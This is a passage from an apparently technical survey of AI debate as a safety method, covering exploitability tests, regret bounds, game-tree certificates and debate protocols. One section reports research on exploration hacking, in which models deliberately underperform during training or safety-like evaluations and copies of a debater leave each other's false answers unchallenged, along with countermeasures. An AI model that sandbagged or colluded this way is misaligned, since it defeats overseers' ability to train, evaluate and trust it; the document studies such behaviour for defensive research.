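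The published results include accuracy, the judge's agreement with the answer key and win rates between nearby versions of the debaters, but no estimate of exploitability. Kenton and colleagues came closest to estimating it when they froze Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Their setup differed from the frozen-debater test only in that Alice was an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with no debate training, and Bob had to defend her when she was right instead of always trying to beat her.

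In *When Debate Fails*, another 2026 experiment, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models for prover-estimator debate on tasks that required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. They present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Choosing the strongest of many critiques

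A cheaper way to look for a strong Bob is to sample many critiques and keep the one that hurts Alice most. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation that studies debate, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, without any training. They sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and $500. A weaker model then scored each complete debate with its estimate of the probability that the solution was correct.

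The most damaging of the 50 critiques is an approximate best response to one fixed solution. It can exploit a flaw that exists only in that solution, which a Bob trained on many questions might never learn to find. But 50 samples will usually miss a rare critique. If the model would write the decisive critique once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it appears among 50 samples is only about 5%.

Arcadia Alignment studied 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. An ordinary critique reduced this problem. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made no clear further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas.

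A stronger critic may still help, since the method could not detect small effects. The researchers had also switched off the model's private reasoning to save money. The critic often listed several false flaws before it reached a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. With private reasoning switched on, the same model might have been a much stronger Bob.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic, one that did not train along with Alice, was no better than no critic, or even worse. The results may differ because reinforcement learning gives Alice many thousands of attempts to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while choosing the best of 20 solutions gives her only 20. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that improving the critic may help only once Alice has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

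The table shows what each experiment held fixed and what it measured.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Trained or selected | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Neither debater | Both debaters, by self-play | Judge accuracy |
| Kirchner and colleagues, separate attacks | Verifier | New sneaky provers | Training steps until an exploit |
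| Kenton and colleagues, debate training | Judge | Both debaters | Alice's accuracy, the judge's agreement with the answer key, win rates |
| Kenton and colleagues, training with the answer key | Judge and an untrained Alice | Bob | How often Bob brought the judge to the right verdict |
| Arcadia Alignment | The models' weights and the judge | Solutions, critiques and replies | Alice's accuracy and win rate |

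A solution's win rate against its strongest critiques is the closest of these figures to an estimate of exploitability. Arcadia Alignment used it mainly to choose solutions, and the model that wrote those solutions had not been trained in debate.

### When the opponent avoids the winning reply

All of these searches assume that Bob will use a winning reply once he can. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only the moves a network tries, so the network could influence what it learns by choosing what to try. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the outcome.

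Buhl and colleagues formally define exploration hacking by two conditions. First, on a significant share of the training questions, the network almost never behaves in the way that training is meant to reinforce. Second, it is able to behave that way, and this ability might show when someone rewords the question or slightly changes the network's weights. The second condition distinguishes exploration hacking from inability. In their example, a debater never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

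Suppose one objection would expose Alice's false answers. An ordinary Bob who raises it once in 10,000 debates would win with it about ten times in 100,000 training debates and learn to raise it more often. A Bob who avoids it would probably never raise it during training, so Alice's reward would stay the same, as it would if she had no weakness.

This is a serious problem when Bob is a copy of the network that plays Alice. Whatever leads the network to give false answers as Alice may also lead it to leave them unchallenged as Bob, even if the copies never communicate. A blind spot they share would have the same effect without either copy acting strategically. Starting Bob from an unrelated model makes both problems less likely, but that model must also be capable enough to find the flaws in Alice's answers.

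Jang and colleagues showed that a network can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned mid-sized language models to underperform on some coding and biology tasks, sometimes only when the context resembled a safety evaluation. They then tried to restore the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. Several of the models resisted, while their performance on other tasks stayed the same or improved. The researchers had measured the ability elsewhere, so they knew the lack of improvement did not reflect a real limit, but in a frozen-debater test the developer would not know how well Bob could have done.

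Some countermeasures worked well on these models. Another language model could usually distinguish them from models that were actually less capable. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to their weights sometimes improved their performance on the tasks where they were deliberately underperforming. Training them to imitate good examples quickly restored the ability, because imitation training does not depend on the outputs the model generates during training. In one case, selected examples from a smaller model were enough to restore it.

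A developer could use the same remedy in the frozen-debater test by training Bob on examples of good critiques before he starts to compete. The examples would have to come from a source such as an answer key, an expert or a trusted model, and there may be no such source for arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

It is less clear how likely a model is to resist training when it has not been trained to do so. Jang and colleagues also tested several leading models that they had not trained to resist, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models rarely underperformed to avoid training when their instructions mentioned only that they were in training. They did so more often when they were given more information or found it in files themselves. Many reasoned about the training but did not act on it. Newer and stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study. The models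 deliberately trained to resist were also fairly easy to catch, since they wrote about their strategy in their reasoning.

### A critic that learns to challenge a liar

Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried a small version of the frozen-debater test in which they knew what Bob should find. The frozen debater, Alice, lied on half of a set of multiple-choice questions. The critic, Bob, could answer all of these questions correctly when asked directly, but the researchers had fine-tuned Bob to accept whatever Alice said about health. They then trained Bob with reinforcement learning and measured how many of Alice's lies about health Bob caught.

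The critic improved, but far more slowly than one without the fine-tuning, and the weaker the judge, the more slowly it learned. A weak judge here was one that often failed to penalise the critic for accepting a lie about health, although giving the correct verdict was always the best policy. Even with a perfect judge, the critic was still improving when training ended. A developer who had stopped early would have seen a critic that challenged few of Alice's lies about health, and could have concluded that there was little to find.

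This experiment measured the critic's accuracy, not how exploitable a trained debater was, and the researchers had built in the critic's reluctance. It is still direct evidence that a frozen-debater test can miss lies that the critic can recognise.

A second experiment trained both debaters and instructed them to perform badly on health questions only. They hid this badly and the judges generally penalised them, but they still recovered much more slowly on health questions than on others, and longer debates increased the delay. Brown and colleagues found that what the debaters learned on other topics had mostly stopped carrying over to health, which made up only a small share of the training questions. The debaters recovered at the same rate on both when trained on equal shares of health and other questions. Removing the instruction made progress on other topics carry over to health again.

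A Bob trained on a broad mixture of questions might therefore improve overall and still fail to challenge Alice on a rare topic. For each topic where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, the developer would have to give Bob enough separate practice and measure Alice's reward. Brown and colleagues caution that they used small models and multiple-choice questions, and that they don't fully understand why the learning stopped carrying over.

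### Proposed exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues use the term exploration guarantee for evidence that a network is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. They suggest six ways to obtain it:

- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Draw many replies from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate what the network should be able to find with more training.
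- Develop mathematical explanations of the network's behaviour that show whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- Examine how the network responds to small disturbances, to identify additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on its reward.
- Build models that explore selectively, and find out whether methods that force exploration work on them.
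- Freeze Alice and train Bob, as in the test above.

In 2025, they knew of no way to turn any of these ideas into a robust guarantee. The later experiments have begun to explore some of them. Arcadia Alignment's method shows the resources needed to draw and score many replies, although it was designed to compare debate rules. Jang et al. and Brown et al. built models that explore selectively. Their results give no general assurance, because a method that works on a model someone has altered in a known way may fail on one that has learned on its own to hold back.

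Several of the proposals have the same weakness as the frozen-debater test. A trusted model that finds no better reply than Bob's may be too weak to find one. A model that predicts the rewards of exploration can learn only from strategies that somebody has tried, so its predictions are least reliable for strategies unlike any of them. Methods that examine the network's internals might avoid this problem, but for large language models they are still research proposals.

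Buhl and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about this line of research. Proving that a network has no hidden goals would require a precise definition of a hidden goal, which nobody has been able to give. Whether the network is passing up reward in a particular game is a much better-defined question. They add that the answer is much more useful if the developer can trust the judge's rewards.

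## Upper bounds from regret guarantees and partial game trees

The proposed exploration guarantees all apply to networks whose training came with no guarantee. Game theorists also have learning algorithms that provably bring players near equilibrium if they follow them for long enough. The proofs limit a quantity called regret, which gives an upper bound on exploitability.

### Regret and the equilibrium gap

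Suppose Alice and Bob play T rounds and can change their policies between rounds. In round t they use the policies Aₜ and Bₜ. Alice's regret is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned by using the best single policy in every round, with Bob's choices unchanged. If ū is her average payoff per round, then

Alice's average regret = (the maximum over A′ of the average of u(A′, Bₜ)) − ū

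Bob's average regret = ū − (the minimum over B′ of the average of u(Aₜ, B′))

Let Ā be the policy of picking one of Alice's T policies at random before a debate and using it throughout, and define B̄ for Bob in the same way. A policy's expected payoff against B̄ is the average of its payoffs against Bob's T policies. The maximum above is therefore ceiling(B̄), and the minimum is floor(Ā). Adding the two regrets cancels ū:

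(ceiling(B̄) − ū) + (ū − floor(Ā)) = ceiling(B̄) − floor(Ā) = gap(Ā, B̄)

If neither player's average regret exceeds 0.02, the equilibrium gap of the average policies is at most 0.04, and so is each player's exploitability.

The result applies to the players' average policies, not the policies they end with. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step. Every round is a draw, and no fixed move would have scored better than ½, so neither player has any regret. Their average policy is the optimal even mixture, but at any moment each is playing a move that loses to another. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to keep every saved version of Alice and pick one at random for each debate.

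Regret is no easier to measure than exploitability, because the developer needs a best response to B̄ to calculate Alice's regret from the record of play. Any particular A′ gives only a lower bound on her regret. An upper bound has to come from a theorem about the learning algorithm, and nobody has proved one for gradient descent on the large networks that play debates.

### Multiplicative weights

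Fortnow and colleagues base their algorithm for solving succinct games on Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm, which has such a theorem. In an example game, Alice and Bob each send one message at the same time, and Alice chooses from n possible messages.

1. Alice gives every message the same weight and picks messages with probability proportional to weight.
2. Bob, who knows her weights, plays a best response to them.
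3. Alice reduces the weight of each message according to how badly it would have done against Bob's reply.
4. They repeat the last two steps for T rounds and average their strategies.

The theorem limits Alice's average regret to 3√(ln n / T), whatever Bob does. Bob's regret cannot be positive, because he did at least as well in every round as any fixed reply would have. The equilibrium gap of the average strategies is therefore at most 3√(ln n / T).

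With 1,000-bit messages, n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln n is about 693. For a gap of at most ε = 0.1, the bound requires 9 × 693/0.01, or about 624,000 rounds. Each round cuts the weight of a message that would have lost outright to Bob's reply by about 4.5%. The number of rounds is proportional to ln n, so doubling the message length only doubles it. Reducing ε to 0.01 would raise it to 62 million.

A developer cares about policies for many questions rather than single messages, so we can treat each possible setting of a network's weights as one action. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, and the same formula gives about 70 trillion rounds for ε = 0.1.

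Even in the simple game, nobody could store 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights. But Bob's earlier replies determine all of them, and a list of 624,000 replies takes up only 78 megabytes. Using the list is difficult because Alice has to draw a message with the right probability from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and Bob has to find a best response to her mixture. Fortnow and colleagues use their solver for NP problems in both steps, and Bob looks only for the best reply to a sample of Alice's messages.

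If the reply's payoff is always within σ of the best possible, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + σ. A developer could therefore replace the solver with a trained critic, provided that someone can prove a limit on σ. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the critic falls short by up to 0.3, the guarantee is 0.4. If nobody knows how far the critic falls short, there is no guarantee, however many rounds the players complete.

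### Short solutions that are hard to find and to check

A near-optimal strategy can be small enough to store even when there are very many possible messages, so its size is not the obstacle. Fortnow and colleagues cite a theorem that each player has a strategy within ε of optimal that chooses with equal probability from a list of about ln n/(2ε²) messages. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages and ε = 0.1, the list has about 35,000 entries and fits in 4.4 megabytes.

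Checking a pair of such lists still means finding the best replies to them. The algorithm by Fortnow and colleagues therefore ends by using the NP solver to check whether any reply beats either list by more than the permitted amount, and it reports failure if one does. It uses best responses both to find the strategies and to check them, so a faster learning algorithm would still need the final check.

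### Treating the AI as an oracle

One approach is to assume that the AI can find best responses. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) models debate as a repeated game with a huge number of possible messages. Each debater can call an optimisation oracle, a hypothetical procedure that takes the opponent's past messages and returns the message that would have done best against them. Each call counts as one time step.

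Even with exact best responses, finding the value of a large game can take too many steps to be practical. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) give both players an oracle that returns a best response to any mixture of the opponent's actions. They prove that finding the value of a game with N actions per player to within ¼ can still take about √N steps. This is far fewer than the N steps needed without an oracle, but for N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it is still about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

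Their proof draws on local search, the problem of finding the lowest point in a landscape by moving from neighbour to neighbour. They construct games in which a best response reveals only a slightly lower neighbouring point. Following these points all the way down may take an extremely long time. It is faster to try about √N random points and walk down from the lowest. A theorem by David Aldous shows that no method does much better.

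This does not contradict the 624,000 rounds of multiplicative weights, because the helpers in the two results have different abilities. Hazan and Koren's oracle takes the opponent's mixture as a list, and writing each entry takes time. Multiplicative weights spreads Alice's probability over nearly all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, so the list would be too long to write. The NP solver can examine the circuit that computes the payoffs and use it to draw samples from the mixture, which a best-response oracle cannot do.

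Randomness inside the oracle also avoids the lower bound. A smooth oracle adds a separate random bonus to the past payoff of every possible message, then chooses the message with the highest total. Alice can play the message it returns, a method Kalai and Vempala introduced as "follow the perturbed leader". With one call per round, her total regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √(T ln N). In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) explained that the work now depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies, 1,000, rather than on the number itself, 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Hazan and Koren's lower bound already allows algorithms to use random numbers, but no algorithm could itself attach an independent bonus to each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, as the smooth oracle does in one step.

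Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also keeps internal regret low. Internal regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing one message with another every time she used it. Low internal regret matters for prover-verifier games, where the proof about the equilibrium gap fails because the payoffs don't add up to a constant. If both players keep their internal regret low, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player gains by departing from the message drawn for them. But their messages may be correlated, so the prover's and verifier's average policies may not form an equilibrium if the two choose messages independently.

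The algorithm needs a lot of compute even if each oracle call needs little. The published formula requires about 11 million calls per round for a 99% chance that the regret bound holds over 624,000 rounds. Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was "not yet practical", although he thought its ideas could improve debate.

### Whether a language model is such an oracle

The oracle assumption treats the developer's problem as already solved. With a true best-response oracle, the developer could check any pair of short lists with one call for each player, since the two replies determine the ceiling and the floor. The check would not require a regret theorem, though the theorem would still help the developer find the strategies.

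We have little reason to think that a language model returns exact best responses for every game. In the satisfiability game, it would have to solve any formula in one step, which Lechner and colleagues consider unlikely for any AI system. A model might come close to a best response on the questions a developer cares about, and the theorem tolerates small shortfalls. But to bound the shortfall, the developer would need an upper bound on what a better opponent could gain, which is what the developer wanted to prove. A test can only refute the assumption, by finding a better reply than the model's.

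The random bonuses are easier to imitate, because sampling a reply from a language model is mathematically the same as adding Gumbel noise to each reply's log probability and choosing the reply with the highest total. Chen and colleagues use this kind of noise in their algorithm. For the theorem to apply, though, the log probabilities would have to rise and fall with the total payoff each reply would have earned so far. Ordinary training does not ensure this for replies the model has never tried.

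Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 100 questions about stories, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and as the judge. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. One version added noise to the scores each debater saw. In another, the debaters sampled their replies at random instead of always giving the most probable one. A third version combined the two. All three raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test), and that result misses the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for testing three versions would require. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy and not regret, so it doesn't show whether the debaters came closer to equilibrium.

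Lechner and colleagues also object that the repeated game has a fixed payoff matrix, so the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides, and that the model assumes the answer at equilibrium is correct. Even a debater with provably low regret could therefore give wrong answers if the judge rewards them.

### A small hidden set of good messages

Most strings of 1,000 bits are gibberish, so the number of messages that matter should be far below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies whether an algorithm can exploit this. The paper assumes that r of the N messages are good, meaning that each earns more than any of the other N − r messages whatever the opponent does. The algorithm isn't given the list of good messages.

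The algorithm starts with a short list of messages and, in the first few rounds, queries an oracle for the best replacement for each one. Because good messages always beat the rest, the oracle returns only good ones. The algorithm then learns to choose among the messages on its list. In case there is no hidden set, it also runs a method that keeps ordinary regret low over all N messages.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that total swap regret grows in proportion to √(T r³ ln r), which doesn't depend on N. Swap regret is what the player could have gained by choosing a separate replacement for each message she used, and it is never smaller than ordinary regret. In a zero-sum debate, low ordinary regret is enough for a small equilibrium gap, and follow-the-perturbed-leader already achieves √(T ln N). If N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and we ignore constant factors, the swap-regret bound is smaller than this only when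 there are at most seven good messages. The swap-regret bound is mainly useful in games that are not zero-sum.

Seven is far too few for a debate. If only one message in 10²⁵⁰ made sense, there would still be about 10⁵¹ sensible messages of 1,000 bits. The assumption also helps only to separate sense from nonsense, which language models already do well, and leaves the harder problem of choosing among sensible objections, whose value depends on what the opponent has claimed. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive in some settings, and have not tested the algorithm on language models.

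### Proofs from part of a game tree

A different kind of upper bound requires no assumption about how the players learned. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, show how to prove that two strategies are close to equilibrium after exploring only part of the game tree. For each unexplored branch, the proof needs a lower and an upper limit on the payoffs inside it. The calculation has three steps:

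1. Assume that Alice gets the lowest possible payoff in every unexplored branch, and compute the floor of her strategy.
2. Assume that she gets the highest possible payoff in every unexplored branch, and compute the ceiling of Bob's strategy.
3. Subtract the floor from the ceiling. The true equilibrium gap is at most this difference.

Anyone can do the calculation in time proportional to the size of the explored part of the tree. The proof holds no matter how the strategies were found, as does the exact best-response calculation in limit hold'em.

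For example, suppose Alice says "yes" or "no", and Bob then chooses between two replies. If she says "yes", his replies give her 0.7 and 0.8. If she says "no", one reply gives her 0.6, and the other is unexplored and could give her anything from 0 to 1. Suppose Alice's strategy is to say "yes", and Bob's is to choose the reply that gives her 0.7 after "yes" and the one that gives her 0.6 after "no". Alice's floor is 0.7. Bob's ceiling is also 0.7, since Alice would get only 0.6 against him by saying "no". The gap is zero whatever the unexplored reply would give her, because Bob never has to use it.

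If the unexplored reply had come after "yes", the proof would have failed because Alice's floor would have dropped to 0. A certificate has to cover everything Bob could do against Alice's strategy and everything Alice could do against his. It can skip positions that arise only if both depart from their strategies. When players take turns, see everything and have the same number of options at each turn, a tree with N endings has an exact certificate with about √N positions.

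Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm explores the tree until it finds a certificate. It repeatedly computes how both players would act if each were optimistic about the unexplored branches, then expands the branches that this play would reach. The table gives some of their results, and all the certificates prove an equilibrium gap of exactly zero. Goofspiel is a bidding game in which players use each of their cards once.

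| Game | Positions in the tree | Share the algorithm explored | Share needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, bids visible | 2,229 | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids visible | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids hidden | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, bids hidden, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

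The Leduc game is infinite because players may raise without limit, and the figure in the table counts positions with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never had to search beyond that point. Within each type of game, the share shrank as the game grew.

Hidden information can make small certificates impossible. Zhang and Sandholm construct a many-round guessing game in which only one player learns the other's past choices, and prove that even an approximate certificate must cover almost the whole tree. Even when a small certificate exists, a program that can learn about the game only by exploring it may take time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate to find one, because it may explore the important branches last.

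The method in this paper assumes that a program can jump to any position in the game. In a follow-up, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), Zhang and Sandholm dropped this assumption. Their method only needs to play the game from start to finish, and it uses a regret-minimising algorithm to improve the strategies. The resulting certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. In experiments, the method gave useful bounds after exploring a small fraction of the tree.

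### What a debate would need

A developer who controls both networks can restart a debate from any point and so has access to the game tree, and debaters have no hidden information. The obstacle, as in the search for best responses, is the number of possible messages. If each side sends one message of 1,000 bits, there are about 10⁶⁰² possible debates, and a certificate that covers the square root of that number still has about 10³⁰¹ positions.

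Bounding Alice's payoff on unexplored branches could reduce the work, but in most debates the judge decides only at the end, so until then her payoff could be anything from 0 to 1. Awarding part of the score after every round would gradually narrow that range. This would save work late in the debate, but the certificate would still have to cover all of Bob's possible opening messages. Covering them without listing each one would require proving a bound for a large group of messages at once, which neural network verifiers cannot yet do for varied text.

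The alternative is to give Bob few options. The developer doesn't need a certificate for both players, because the game's value cannot exceed 1, and so

exploitability of A ≤ 1 − floor(A)

Computing the floor requires going through Bob's options but not Alice's. Suppose Alice always gives the same reply to the same history, and Bob's only choice in each of 20 rounds is which of two subclaims to challenge. Each question then has about a million (2²⁰) possible debates. If the judge is a model, a computer could run all of them, and Alice's worst result would be her exact floor on that question. Doing this for 1,000 randomly chosen questions would take about a billion debates. With 95% confidence, her average shortfall from a perfect score over all such questions would be at most 0.04 higher than in the sample.

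This would be a real upper bound on exploitability, and it would catch an obfuscated argument with a million steps, because one of the debates ends at the false step. But each extra round doubles the number of debates, so 30 rounds would take about a trillion debates for the same 1,000 questions. The bound also applies only to the game in which Bob is restricted. If the rules also let him write his own objections, he might have a winning reply that didn't appear in any of the billion debates on that question.

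## Debate protocols in which a fixed test opponent is enough

A developer can run every possible debate only if the rules leave Bob few options. Some protocols make this unnecessary because they come with a strategy for Bob and a proof that it defeats wrong claims whatever Alice does. The developer can then test Alice against that one Bob without searching for a stronger one.

### One opponent for each policy, or one for all

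Two guarantees sound alike:

- For every policy that gives wrong answers, there is some Bob who beats it.
- There is one Bob who beats every policy that gives wrong answers.

In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others. Similarly, a debate protocol may guarantee that any Alice who gives wrong answers loses to some Bob, without guaranteeing that the same Bob beats every such Alice. With only the weaker guarantee, a developer can't conclude much when Alice beats a particular Bob, because her answers may be right or it may take a different Bob to beat her. If the protocol prescribes one Bob who beats every Alice who gives wrong answers, a long run of victories over him is evidence that her answers are right.

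The first guarantee corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob then chooses his reply. The second corresponds to a dominant strategy, which works whatever the other side does. For ideal players who may randomise, the order of choice doesn't affect the payoffs, because the most Alice can guarantee herself equals the least Bob can hold her to. A single randomised strategy for Bob can therefore hold every Alice to the game's value. But running that strategy might take exponential time, and a strategy is useful only if someone can write it down and run it.

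### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a protocol with a prescribed strategy for each side. Suppose Alice claims that a long calculation ends in "yes":

1. Alice writes out every step of the calculation.
2. Bob repeats the calculation and names a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct.

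If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob will find it if he repeats the calculation. He then wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computation. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

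Some steps can be questions that people answer. If a language model drafts a contract, for instance, one step might be whether a certain sentence means what the client wanted. The debaters predict what people would say about each sentence, and the judge asks real people only about the one in dispute.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she might state that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The debaters then settle the step with a random number they generate together, so that neither can rig it, and move on. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people on that question. The honest side wins at least three fifths of such debates against any opponent. If the polls and the debates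 are independent, the majority result of about 130 repetitions is right 99% of the time.

This version requires that small errors in the probabilities have only a small effect on the result. An average of many answers meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because changing one answer reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use K for the largest factor by which such errors can grow. The number of human judgments is proportional to K². With the published constants, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a tighter proof could presumably reduce this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a version of the theorem with different constants.

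The main restriction is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. In the satisfiability game, her argument for "no" had one line for each of 10⁹⁰ assignments, so she could not use it in this kind of debate. She could use an obfuscated argument with a million steps, but she would have to write them all, and Bob would have to repeat only about as many. She could no longer use a few choices to create an argument far too long for Bob to check. But the protocol also excludes correct conclusions whose full justification is too long to write.

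Bob's prescribed strategy also assumes that he can accurately predict human judgment at every step. In practice, a trained model would have to play Bob, and the developer would have to show that it finds errors as often as the theorem guarantees. The developer could estimate this rate by planting errors in correct transcripts, but Alice's own errors might be harder to find than the planted ones.

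In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. They study proofs by a single prover for calculations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment. According to Li and colleagues, their method works if errors in a small share of the source's answers would not change the result, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure. The judge's own checks then replace the prescribed opponent.

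### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require Alice to write out the whole argument, but it comes with only the weaker guarantee, that some Bob beats each dishonest policy. At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". The rules draw a random verdict with that probability, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has four steps:

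1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The rules draw truth values for the subclaims from Bob's estimate and work out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains on average if Bob's new estimate differs from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
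4. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so if Bob lies early and corrects himself later, he loses more than he gained.

This design lets Bob win without finding the flaw. Suppose exactly one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 1/q of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate will probably be off by only 1/q, so she earns very little.

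Alice may lose with a right answer if no stable argument for it is available. An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can grow by at most a factor of ρ in the conclusion. Instability doesn't help Alice win with a wrong answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness and not for safety. The 2025 version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumed a stability condition for this protocol, so a developer using that safety case would now have to defend the corrected condition.

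If Bob had unlimited computation, this protocol would also have a prescribed opponent, a Bob who always reports the true answer to every subclaim. Against him, no Alice could earn more than the reward due for her correct answers. A Bob with limited computation can't know all the true answers, so the proof gives him probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. These probabilities only have to pass Alice's own tests, so they depend on her policy.

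Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both players the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He expects a stronger or very different Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

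### Whether Alice's payoff shows that training succeeded

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a developer can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. If her payoff is about what an honest player would get, her answers should be right, and if training fails, her payoff should fall below a known threshold.

Let R be the honest reward, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate of depth d. The theorem promises that some Bob holds Alice to at most R times her share of right answers, plus a small tolerance. But the developer measures her payoff against the Bob that training produced. Write σ for that tolerance plus the amount by which the trained Bob does worse than the Bob in the theorem. Then

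Alice's payoff ≤ R × (share of right answers) + σ

and therefore

share of wrong answers ≤ 1 − (Alice's payoff − σ)/R.

If Alice earns exactly R, this limit is σ/R. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, R is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. To show that at most 5% of her answers are wrong, the developer has to know that σ is below about 0.000012. By comparison, a single reward in the last round can be as large as 1. If the trained Bob falls short by an average of 0.001, the limit is above 400% and therefore uninformative.

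So a high payoff shows success only if Bob is very close to a best response. The paper's proof that equilibrium implies right answers assumes that Bob's policy is within a small amount of the best available. The paper recommends several training updates for Bob after each one for Alice, which should bring him closer to a best response but doesn't measure how far away he still is.

An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least R on nearly all questions against any Bob. If the real Alice clearly earns less, either she isn't playing that honest strategy or no such strategy is available to her. The developer can therefore detect this failure with any Bob, but needs a strong one to recognise success.

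Guan and Hou's experiment shows how a prover could get a high payoff without being honest, by exploiting a weak estimator. They list an estimator that plays a best response among the theory's assumptions, and they updated theirs five times for every update of the prover. They still report that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But both players were models with only a billion parameters, trained for at most 100 iterations, and the estimator learned to match truth labels from stronger models, not to lower the prover's payoff. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how larger models would behave under the exact rules.

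### Sampling from a stable argument

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that covers the same stable arguments and has a prescribed Bob who needs little computation. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into q subclaims and states which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these statements into her answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
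3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her statement about it by dividing it up in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim. Alice loses if her statement about it is wrong.

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims has a total weight of at least 1 if reversing them all would change the answer. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the subclaims together can have under this rule. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

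Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. Correcting all her false statements would change the answer, so the subclaims they concern have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which statements are false.

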